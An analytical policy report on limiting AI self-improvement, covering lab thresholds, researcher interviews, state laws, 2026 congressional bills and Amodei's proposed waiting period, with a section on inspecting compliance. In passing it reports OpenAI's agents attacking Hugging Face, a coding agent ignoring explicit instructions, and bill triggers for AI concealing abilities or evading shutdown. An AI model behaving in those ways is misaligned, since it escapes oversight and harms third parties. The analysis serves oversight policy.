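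Anthropic's top threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, which is near the bottom of Google DeepMind's scale. OpenAI's upper threshold requires a fivefold speedup. Anthropic measured its threshold in effective compute, or training compute adjusted for better algorithms. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year, so two years' growth in one would be roughly a thousandfold (35 × 35).

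The choice of baseline matters as much as the multiple. METR compared Anthropic's progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when reasoning models had probably already sped up progress. If progress in that period ran at 1.5 times the 2018 to 2024 average, METR's doubling would be a threefold speedup by the policy's baseline, and its low figure of 1.3 would be almost two. This may be why Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. McCandlish promised on 5 November that the company would soon report where it stood against the policy.

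The companies also differ in what they do when a model crosses a threshold. For models at its lower level, which GPT-6.2 Astra reached in November, OpenAI's framework requires strong security against theft but does not limit how researchers use them. At the upper level, it requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has worked out adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind recommends stronger protection of the model's weights. Since September 2025, it has also reviewed the safety case before large-scale internal deployment; previously it did so only before release. That change is the closest any of the three companies has come to a check on automated research before it starts.

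Anthropic's 2025 policy called for better security and a written argument that the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards fell short. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. OpenAI had loosened its framework in a similar way in April 2025, reserving the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both changes make sense for a company that expects rivals to carry on regardless, but they weaken its commitments most when competitors are close behind or ahead.

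By contrast, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and it began to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. In the week after OpenAI restricted research on Astra in August, the computing power allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training it analysed. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. A rule that restricts one named model will mostly shift work to the next best model, which still slows research if that model is much worse.

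The companies also judge themselves. At OpenAI an internal safety group advises, the chief executive or someone he appoints decides, and a committee of the board can step in. At Anthropic the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide whether the company has crossed its threshold. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the responsible scaling officer is McCandlish, a founder of the company, which was then preparing to sell shares to the public.

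### What AI researchers think of red lines

Researchers had doubts about fixed thresholds before most of these numbers existed. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits.

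Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought it would speed up every other risk, or that institutions would not keep up. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. The researchers disagreed more about how this would happen. Those at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would overcome. The company researchers have seen more of the technology, but their employers also benefit if investors believe in it.

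Of the 20 who gave a clear view on deployment, half expected companies to reserve models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected companies to release them. The paper's abstract gives a higher count for internal use, 17 of 25, but for a somewhat broader question. Those who expected internal use thought companies would want to deny competitors the advantage and would get more value from scarce computing power by using it for research. Others expected the need for revenue to force a release. Events have supported both views, since OpenAI sells a model rated High for self-improvement, while Anthropic's fastest progress came with models it had not released.

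The interviewees disagreed about red lines, which the paper defines as limits that should trigger a major response by developers or governments, and even supporters saw problems with them. A forecasting researcher argued that the more precisely a red line is defined, the less closely it matches the danger it is meant to mark. A score on a named test is easy to check but may have little to do with an intelligence explosion, while "autonomous self-improvement" is more relevant but harder to check. A researcher at a frontier company expected verification to be extremely difficult, and some interviewees thought enforcement would require an unjustifiable amount of surveillance.

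Interviewees also worried that a red line could be drawn too early and block useful work, or too late to have any effect. One thought that AI might reach a fixed threshold that turned out to be "not that big of a deal". OpenAI's lower threshold may be an example, since customers were using GPT-6.2 Astra on the day the company announced the rating, although a few weeks without a disaster is weak evidence. A former company researcher made the best case for red lines when he called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule is at least hard to dispute, which matters when the company applying it also decides whether it has been broken.

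Almost all the interviewees favoured some form of transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed limits, often without being asked. They most often suggested compulsory reports on how far a company had automated its research and more visibility into models used internally.

The study is limited evidence of what the field thinks. The interviewers invited 182 people and recruited ten of the 25 interviewees through personal connections and recommendations, one author alone identified the themes, and Claude sorted the interviewees into categories for the charts. The interviewees' arguments are more useful than the proportions in the charts. The specification problem in particular has since become easier to see, because there is now a precise figure, 26%, and nobody can say what should happen when it reaches 50%.

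### Which laws apply inside the company

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, and the European Union has its AI Act. None of these laws sets a level of automation at which research must slow down or stop, though bills introduced since June 2026 would. The laws differ mainly in whether they apply to a model before its release.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, directly covers developers' internal use of their own models. Its strictest rules apply to developers that pass its computing threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets round their oversight. They must review their safeguards when they decide to use a model extensively inside the company. Every three months, or on another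 reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks. The law also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger.

The gap comes from how the law defines "catastrophic." The definition covers a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through help with making weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an AI system without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. The list doesn't include faster research, so if AI came to lead half of a company's research, the company would have to tell the state only if its own assessment linked that to one of the listed dangers.

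SB 53 also requires a public report on each new frontier model, but only when the developer makes the model available to others. A company that trained three models in four months and kept them for its own researchers would not have to publish a report on any of them. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Twenty of OpenAI's heaviest agent users, at $7,000 each per day, use about that much computing in a week.

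New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have become a real limit. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The act is still stricter in some respects. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days, and the act creates a state office to oversee them. That office would learn from incident reports when automated research had gone wrong, but not when it was progressing very fast without an incident.

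The EU's AI Act has the heaviest penalties but also the largest gap in coverage. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the main duties begin when a company puts a model on the European market. The act does not apply to research, testing and development before then, and its preamble also excludes models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. That exclusion might cover a model that only helped to design its successor, though the Commission could argue that the successor is a product and that designing it was essential.

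The code of practice that accompanies the act covers more of what developers do internally. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it, and following it is a recognised way to comply with the act. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider when identifying systemic risks, and it always requires them to assess the risk of losing control of a model. They must do this throughout the model's life, including during development. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the act's computing threshold, which can be well before its release. The Commission may therefore know about a powerful model while its developer is still deciding whether to sell it. If the developer keeps the model for its own research, it is uncertain whether the Commission can demand anything more.

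## Bills, bans and waiting periods, June to December 2026

Between June and December 2026, several members of Congress and the head of one leading company proposed a kind of limit on automated research that existing laws don't include. *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, an article in the economics newsletter Noahpinion, calls the use of AI to design better AI the biggest question in the debate about slowing AI down.

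### From aircraft to a reactor

Anthropic had supported transparency laws and export controls on chips for several years. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had become dangerous enough to need binding rules. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* takes aviation as the model, since aircraft are essential to the economy but can kill many people if designed or operated badly. Under the proposal, a qualified outside body would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If the risks were unacceptable, the government could block or reverse the model's release.

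Amodei's list in June already included automated research, but only as something to test for. The aviation model does not suit internal deployment well, because a power to block releases does not affect a model that a company keeps for its own research. Amodei thought the most powerful systems might soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, and might then need stricter rules, but he advised against adopting those rules before the danger arose.

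The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents made Congress move faster. OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July, and two days later two members of the House had a bill ready, the AI Kill Switch Act. The sponsors of two later bills also cited the attack. The White House had recently restricted new models from OpenAI and Anthropic over possible security risks, which worried foreign governments whose countries use the models. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio had just asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" when the two representatives unveiled their bill.

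In the same month, more than 1,300 employees of major AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to MeriTalk, they wanted governments to support an international effort to find technical and political ways to manage AI development as it became more automated. Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes one signatory, Dean Ball, who said that most of the signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". They evidently expected progress to accelerate a great deal.

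Amodei adopted the employees' phrase in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents that behaved as badly could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them, but he believed an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

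His plan had three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners with lasting, employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

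The Indian Express reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the industry needed to pace the frontier. Others were hostile. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article, reports that David Sacks, co-chair of the President's science and technology council, said Amodei had no business running Anthropic if he truly believed AI could end humanity. President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI, wins".

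On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry, and he applauds a new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A company that ignored the accord would break no law, so the accord mainly shows which measures the administration would accept if they were voluntary.

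In November the Democrats won control of the next Congress, which meets in January 2027. The Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος mentions this in *Anthropic* (2026) as background to Amodei's second essay on pacing, published on 30 November. In that essay he compared his main proposal to a nuclear reactor's control rod.

### Five bills

By then, members of Congress had drafted or announced at least five bills on frontier AI. The bills differ greatly in how much they would require of a company that automates its research.

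The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is the mildest. It covers companies that sign a memorandum of understanding with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to have their frontier models tested before release. NIST could sign only if the company agreed to disclose, on request, how much of the research behind the new model AI had done. NIST could ask for any measure of this that the company already kept, an estimate of how much AI had done without human review, and the method behind that estimate. NIST would also have to test whether the model could carry out AI research autonomously.

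George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, announced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act at the end of August. PolicyRisk's bill database lists it as introduced, with the number H.R. 10180. The bill carries no penalty, because a company can decline to sign. Harrigan's office stressed that participation would remain voluntary and that companies would face no new mandates, according to MeriTalk.

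The audit bill, introduced in July, would go further by requiring large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, took it from a longer draft they had published by June, called the Great American AI Act. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft would give the federal AI testing centre a statutory basis. The draft could also override several state laws, including three on frontier developers. An auditor can look further into a company than someone who tests a finished model, but would examine automated research only if the terms of the audit included it.

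The other three bills would give the government power to stop something. Here they are beside the monitoring bill.

| Bill | What it covers | Main duty or limit | Who would enforce it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Developers that agree to federal testing | Disclose on request how much AI helped to build a model | NIST | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue, and generally models that took at least $100 million of computing power | Report incidents; be able to shut down, slow or suspend a model | Department of Homeland Security | Up to $20 million a day |
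| Human Control Over AI Act | Models that recursively self-improve or that change their own goals or controls | No such models until safeguards exist and an agency approves | A new agency | Criminal penalties for employees who disable safeguards or knowingly deploy an unauthorised model |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligent AI, and other advanced AI until rules exist | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI development | A new cabinet department | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company |

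These bills were at different stages. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, were due to introduce the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, was still planning the Human Control Over AI Act at the end of September. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) relays its contents from a summary Khanna gave CNBC. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their proposed ban on 3 September, when Sanders's office called it "forthcoming", and unveiled it on 23 September. It still had no bill number that day, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

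### What the bills would count as self-improvement

The monitoring bill does not define self-improvement, and does not need to, because companies would report how much AI contributed rather than comply with a limit. This suits early-stage RSI, in which AI's share of the work rises gradually. The estimate of work done without human review would be especially useful, although rubber-stamping would presumably still count as review. The information would also arrive late. NIST tests models before release, so it would not test a model that a company kept for its own researchers, and would learn of that model's contribution only if the company later submitted a successor.

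Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Homeland Security secretary would decide when to order a shutdown or slowdown, after consulting the director of national intelligence and the Commerce secretary. Politico lists the possible triggers: an AI system that conceals its abilities or evades shutdown, a loss of control, and conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Fast automated research alone would not meet any of these conditions. But companies would have to build the means to slow a model down, and a later law on self-improvement could use them.

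The fine of $20 million a day would hurt smaller companies much more than larger ones. A company with $500 million in annual AI revenue earns about $1.4 million a day, so the fine would soon ruin it. A company with $50 billion would lose about 15% of its revenue for as long as the violation lasted. It might accept that for a few weeks if it thought it was about to win the AI race.

Khanna's bill comes closest to regulating RSI by name. Stan reports that it would ban models that recursively self-improve, as well as models that change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls on their own. The scope of the ban depends on whether "on their own" also applies to self-improvement. If it does, the bill would forbid only full RSI, which no company has achieved. Otherwise, it might forbid much of the research that Anthropic gave Claude to do in 2026. The ban would last until federal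 guardrails existed and the agency approved the activity, so it would eventually become a licensing requirement.

The licensing system would cover training and deploying models. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier company and report directly to the agency, which would also regulate advanced chips. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. Khanna drew up these terms after talking to safety organisations, including METR, and said he had not based them on what AI executives wanted.

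Sanders and Casar define superintelligence by what a system can do, regardless of how it gained that ability. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an official summary of their bill, the definition covers any AI system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* describes the ban as applying to AI that exceeds human ability, but under the summary's wording, matching it would be enough. A prosecutor could argue that some products on sale in 2026 already match human performance on a broad range of tasks.

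Casar also pointed to a ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call says include deceiving people, helping to design weapons of mass destruction and modifying the system's own functions. This is the provision closest to self-improvement, but like the Asilomar principle of 2017, it may not cover a model that builds a separate successor.

The temporary pause might matter more for RSI than the permanent ban. If the pause covered frontier model training, it would also stop early-stage RSI, because no company could lawfully train a successor that its models had helped design. The pause would end once the new department had rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

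The penalties are meant to be frightening, and the summary compares the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill's "corporate death penalty" is a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business (MeriTalk, 2026). This would deter a company that knew it was breaking the law, but the vaguer the definition, the harder it would be for a court to impose so extreme a sentence. Some safety advocates also had reservations. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which had backed the AI Kill Switch Act, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

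### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's essay of 30 November set out five principles for a federal law, which the progressive news site Common Dreams (2026) summarises. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies would have to wait before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors. They would also have to meet mandatory safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

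Two of these, the risk assessments and the waiting period, go beyond his June plan in a way that matters for RSI, because they apply to a model before its release. Zvi supports the assessments but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that a determined company could not game. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote a separate framework to comply with California's law, alongside its own scaling policy. He is also unsure that compulsory testing would have any effect, since the major companies already test their models before release.

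The waiting period is the most original part of Amodei's essay. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes it at length. Amodei argues that recursive self-improvement (RSI) ranges widely, from mundane work such as writing data-filtering code to full RSI, and he wants a principled way to draw a line somewhere in between.

His rule would apply when a company finishes training a frontier model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones. For a set period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, nobody could use that model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. People would use the time to study and test the model and improve its safeguards. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. When the period ends, the model could be used to improve future ones.

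Amodei compared the waiting period to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, writing that it would keep the AI automation loop from accelerating out of control. In a reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split more atoms, and operators push in the rods to absorb some of the neutrons and slow the chain reaction. The comparison slightly overstates what a waiting period would do. Control rods reduce how much each round of the reaction adds to the next, but a waiting period only makes the rounds less frequent and doesn't shrink each improvement, so it would slow a runaway loop without ending it.

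Anthropic adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to improve the capabilities of future models. Safety research is exempt, as Freedom Bunker notes. Amodei said the period might grow over time, and that even a limited delay is enough to stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

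Before a legislature could adopt the rule, someone would have to define when the waiting period starts. Training has several stages, so companies could use an unfinished version before training officially ends. They could also improve their models in many small steps, so that no version is "significantly" more capable than the last. The safety exemption is a problem too, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably counts as safety research but also makes the model a better researcher. These problems are separate from whether an inspector could tell if a company had complied.

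### How much time it would add

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond Anthropic's control. If research stopped completely during each waiting period, the added delay would be six times the length of one wait. The length of the wait also limits how many generations could follow one another in a year, even if a company could train each new model instantly once the wait ended.

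| Waiting period | Time added over six generations | Most generations in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 360 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 540 days | 4 |

So Anthropic's version would add less than three months, and the longest version of Amodei's proposal about a year and a half. The better argument for a waiting period is that it limits how many generations of models a company can produce in a year. A 14-day wait would barely slow a company that takes eight months to produce a new generation. If automation cut the eight months to a few days, the wait would become the slowest part of the process. A 90-day wait would allow no more than about four generations a year, however good the models became.

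The real delay would be shorter than the table suggests, because research would not stop during the wait. The company's staff and its older models would carry on. Suppose research goes s times as fast with the new model as without it. A wait of W days then delays progress by

W × (1 − 1/s)

If the new model would double the speed of research, a 90-day wait delays research by 90 × ½ = 45 days, or 270 days over six generations. Anthropic's 14-day wait delays it by 7 days, or 42 over six generations. If the new model would speed research up by a quarter, a 90-day wait delays it by 18 days. The rule would therefore hold a company back most when a new model was most useful for research, which is when Amodei wants it to. The delay would be even shorter if the company saved up experiments for the new model to run on the first day after the wait.

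### Too short, or no substitute for a ban

Häggström says the 14-day offer "very nearly makes me speechless". After the September essay, he had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. Once he saw the numbers, he changed the 50 to 85. That is about right for a company that needs eight months per generation, since 14 extra days would slow it by about 5%. A 90-day wait would slow it to about 66 km/h. With one-month generations, the same waits would give 61 and 22 km/h, if research stopped during them. His figure of 85 therefore fits the pace of 2026 better than the runaway loop the rule is meant for. He would still object to any of these speeds, because he wants AI development to stop.

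He also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. In his view, someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever others do. Amodei argues for waiting together because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead. If the next company then set the pace, the world might gain very little time. This is a practical reply to a moral argument, and it does not show that Anthropic could wait only 14 days, since the company had just delayed its next model's main training run by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

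A social media user quoted by Freedom Bunker complained that Anthropic had missed its schedule and rebranded the delay as moral restraint. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if its safety work was not far enough along by January. In its prospectus, Anthropic had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month in late October, describing it as a way to strengthen protection against theft of the model's weights. This makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the safety reason for the essay, although a company selling shares also has reason to present a delay in the best light.

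Casar objects that slowing down is the wrong aim. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," he wrote on the night of the essay, as Common Dreams reports. Khanna's plan for a ban until safeguards exist rests on a similar view, that companies should have to show their research is safe before continuing it. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, pointed out that Amodei opposes full RSI but that his policies would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line". The waiting period supports this point, because on day 91 it would no longer prevent a company from letting the model build its successor alone, though one of the other rules might.

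Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks authoritarian countries might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that it is possible to build AI safely. Zvi finds no explanation in the essay for that last belief, and wishes Amodei would say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every country joined it. His answer would show whether his disagreement with Sanders and Casar is mostly about China or about how dangerous AI is.

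A law could also combine a ban with a waiting period by forbidding full RSI and imposing a wait on everything short of it. The ban would then have a narrower and more defensible target than AI that matches human ability. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would probably not be satisfied. They argued that case-by-case regulation must fail because nobody knows how to determine reliably how dangerous a model will be, and that AI companies might carry on dangerously with "a stamp of approval". This objection applies most strongly to Amodei's tests and thresholds. It applies less to a waiting period, which can begin before anyone has judged the model safe, though somebody would have to judge whether the wait had been long enough.

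### Incumbents and China

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that only companies with large legal teams can cope with such rules, so the incumbents would end up writing them and shutting everyone else out. He also complained that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would be able to switch it off.

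The charge of favouring incumbents is fair for audits, evaluators and risk reports, which cost a small company proportionally more, but it fits the waiting period badly. Under Anthropic's version, only models that advance the frontier would have to wait, so a company in second place could use its newest model immediately while the leader could not. A federal law with the same wording would help challengers catch up. It would hurt Anthropic whenever the company was ahead, though a cynic could say that Anthropic wants it for the times when it falls behind.

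Le Pogam's worry about officials deserves more attention. The White House imposed its summer restrictions abruptly, and a president with the power to block models could use it against companies he disliked. Amodei had already asked in June for protection against political favouritism and for the power to be limited to four named risks. The agency's discretion to lengthen the waiting period and the Homeland Security secretary's power in the AI Kill Switch Act would be worth little without similar limits.

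The other common objection is that a slowdown in the United States helps China. Amodei himself wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If 90-day waits applied only to American companies, and research stopped during them, six generations of models would add 540 days of delay, which is longer than even a 12-month lead. If research continued during the waits, and each new model would have doubled its speed, the real delay would be 270 days, or about nine months, which is still most of a 12-month lead. The calculation leaves out anything that would also slow China. For instance, Chinese companies that learn from American models would have less to learn from if those models arrived later.

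Amodei replies that the United States can restrain China by other means, chiefly the chip export measures in the annual defence bill, and that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Sanders would negotiate with China. He told the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan had been "smart enough" to make a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, the Los Angeles Times reported. Both replies imply that a long waiting period would work much better if China adopted one too. The 14-day version hardly raises this problem, because the waits add up to 84 days over six generations, far less than any estimate of the US lead.

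Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, liked much of Amodei's essay but did not trust his company, Anthropic. Bullock said the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was an industry draft from October, which would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Amodei's essay opposes broad federal override of state laws, and he promised to make passing his five principles one of his top priorities. As a test, Bullock proposed that somebody write the strong bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

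### The new Congress

Any 2026 bills that have not become law expire with the old Congress on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then decide which bills reach a vote. In September the Sanders–Casar ban was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that could not agree even on much weaker rules. The elections improved its chances of a hearing, but many Democrats may still prefer something milder.

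The larger obstacle is the president, whose term runs until January 2029. If Trump vetoes a bill, Congress can override him only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so a ban would need many Republican votes. In September Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he has repeatedly called its development a race that the United States must win. A compulsory waiting period, which would make the leading American companies stop using their best models for up to three months, is hard to reconcile with that view.

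Trump has accepted smaller measures, though, including the voluntary accord and the hotline with China, and his White House restricted new models. The monitoring bill imposes nothing on companies that stay out of federal testing and has a Republican co-sponsor, so he would have little reason to veto it. The AI Kill Switch Act and the audit bill also have Republican sponsors. Supporters could attach a measure like these to a bill he wants to sign, as lawmakers did when they added chip tracking to the defence bill.

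The new majority can also act without the president's signature. House and Senate committees can hold hearings and demand documents from companies, including the figures on automated research that the monitoring bill would collect only from companies that volunteer them. A subpoena would not slow research, but Congress could learn from it how much time each new model saves its developer, and so how long a waiting period would have to be.

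States do not need Trump's approval either, unless Congress overrides their laws. In September Governor Newsom ordered California's agencies to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced his own plan. Amodei says states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas. A waiting period in California would cover several leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and would give Anthropic an early chance to pass Bullock's test.

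## How a limit on self-improvement could be inspected and enforced

Suppose Congress adopts a simple version of the waiting period Amodei proposed. For 60 days after a company finishes training a frontier model, nobody may use that model for capabilities research, meaning work intended to make future models more capable. If a company finishes training on 1 March, the ban lasts until 30 April. An inspector who arrives in May to check whether the company complied will depend almost entirely on records kept in March and April.

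### Sixty days inside a company

The inspector has to establish when training ended, which is hard because training has several stages. A company could declare it finished after the first, so that most of the 60 days would pass before the model was very useful. Or it could say that training was still going on and use the unfinished model in the meantime. A better rule would ban every version, finished or not, as soon as it clearly outperformed the best model that had already completed a waiting period. The 60 days would then run from the last significant change.

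Companies often keep updating a model after release, so the rule also needs a fixed point of comparison. If an update counted as significant only when it raised test scores by 5%, a company could make ten updates of 1% each and end up with a model more than 10% better without triggering a new wait. Comparing each update with the last version that completed its wait would prevent this. To make that comparison, an inspector needs a model registry that lists every version with its dates, its test scores, the version it was built from and a digital fingerprint of its weights, as in Shavit's scheme. The inspector can then check that the model on the company's computers is the one in the registry.

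Exempt work is the hardest part. The technology blog Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work under its 14-day rule. Suppose that on 20 March a safety researcher asks the new model to fix a crash in the company's training code so that she can run more tests. The repaired code will also help to train the next model. An inspector can trace where the code went, but asking the researcher what she intended would not settle what kind of work this was. A law could let the new model work only on safety projects that the company had registered beforehand, and keep their results out of the next model until 30 April. An access log would record which person or agent used the model, when, and for which project. An experiment log would record what went into each experiment and who used the results. These restrictions would also delay real safety improvements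 to the next model, so the regulator would have to grant some exceptions.

The company is still allowed to use its older models, so it could try to get around the ban through them. It could train a small model on the new model's answers to give it some of the new model's ability. The registry should therefore record where each model's training data came from, and the ban should also cover any model trained on the new model's answers. The company could also have the new model write a research plan for an older model to carry out. The access log would show the request, but an employee could still read the plan on a screen and retype it. Some leakage of this kind seems tolerable, because a few retyped ideas are probably worth much less than thousands of agents running on the new model.

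If the company starts selling access to the model on 15 March, other AI developers may buy it and could then do the research that the company is barred from doing. The law would have to bind customers too, or delay the release. The access log would record customers' accounts but not their purposes.

All of this assumes that the logs are complete. A compute ledger, which records how many chips each project used and for how long, can reveal work that is missing from the other logs. Suppose the company has 100,000 chips. Over 60 days they provide 6 million chip-days, and the ledger should account for all of them, including idle time. A small percentage error can hide a lot of computing, just as it can hide a lot of material at a large plutonium plant. If 2% of the chip-days are missing, that equals 2,000 chips running for the whole period. At the speed assumed earlier for training, those chips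 could generate about 5 trillion tokens with a 400-billion-parameter model, a third as much text as such a model might be trained on.

### Making a pause visible to outsiders

Inspectors would be reading the company's own records, and the blog Tech Trenches argues that no other records exist for Anthropic's pauses. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date for its next big training run or will see the run begin. Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could judge whether work counts as safety research, but according to the blog it does not say that anyone checks the 14 days or logs which jobs used the model. The blog accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

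The objection is fair, and a regulator would need several powers to meet it. It could require companies to file the planned dates of each large training run in advance, so that any later delay could be measured against those dates. It could also require them to deposit a fingerprint of their logs with an outside body every day. The logs would no longer match the fingerprint if anyone later changed a line, so a company could not rewrite its records undetected, though it could still make a false entry on the day.

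To catch false entries in the compute ledger, the regulator needs a record the company doesn't control. If a company rents its chips, an inspector can compare the ledger with the cloud provider's bills, which show how many chips the company used. For a company that owns its data centres, the electricity supplier's meter readings are a much rougher substitute.

The regulator should also be able to test the ban. On 20 March an inspector could submit a forbidden job to the new model and see whether the company's software refused it. Tech Trenches argues for enforcing rules in software, based on experience with coding agents, one of which twice ignored an instruction written in capitals: "rules are requests and hooks in code are laws." A ban enforced in software is also easier to check, because the inspector can read the blocking code and see when anyone switched it off.

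### Embedded evaluators

Some outsiders already have part of this access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. METR can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR may also explain what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees.

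METR is the only evaluator on the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators on the lowest tier, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI has promised to admit evaluators in a similar way.

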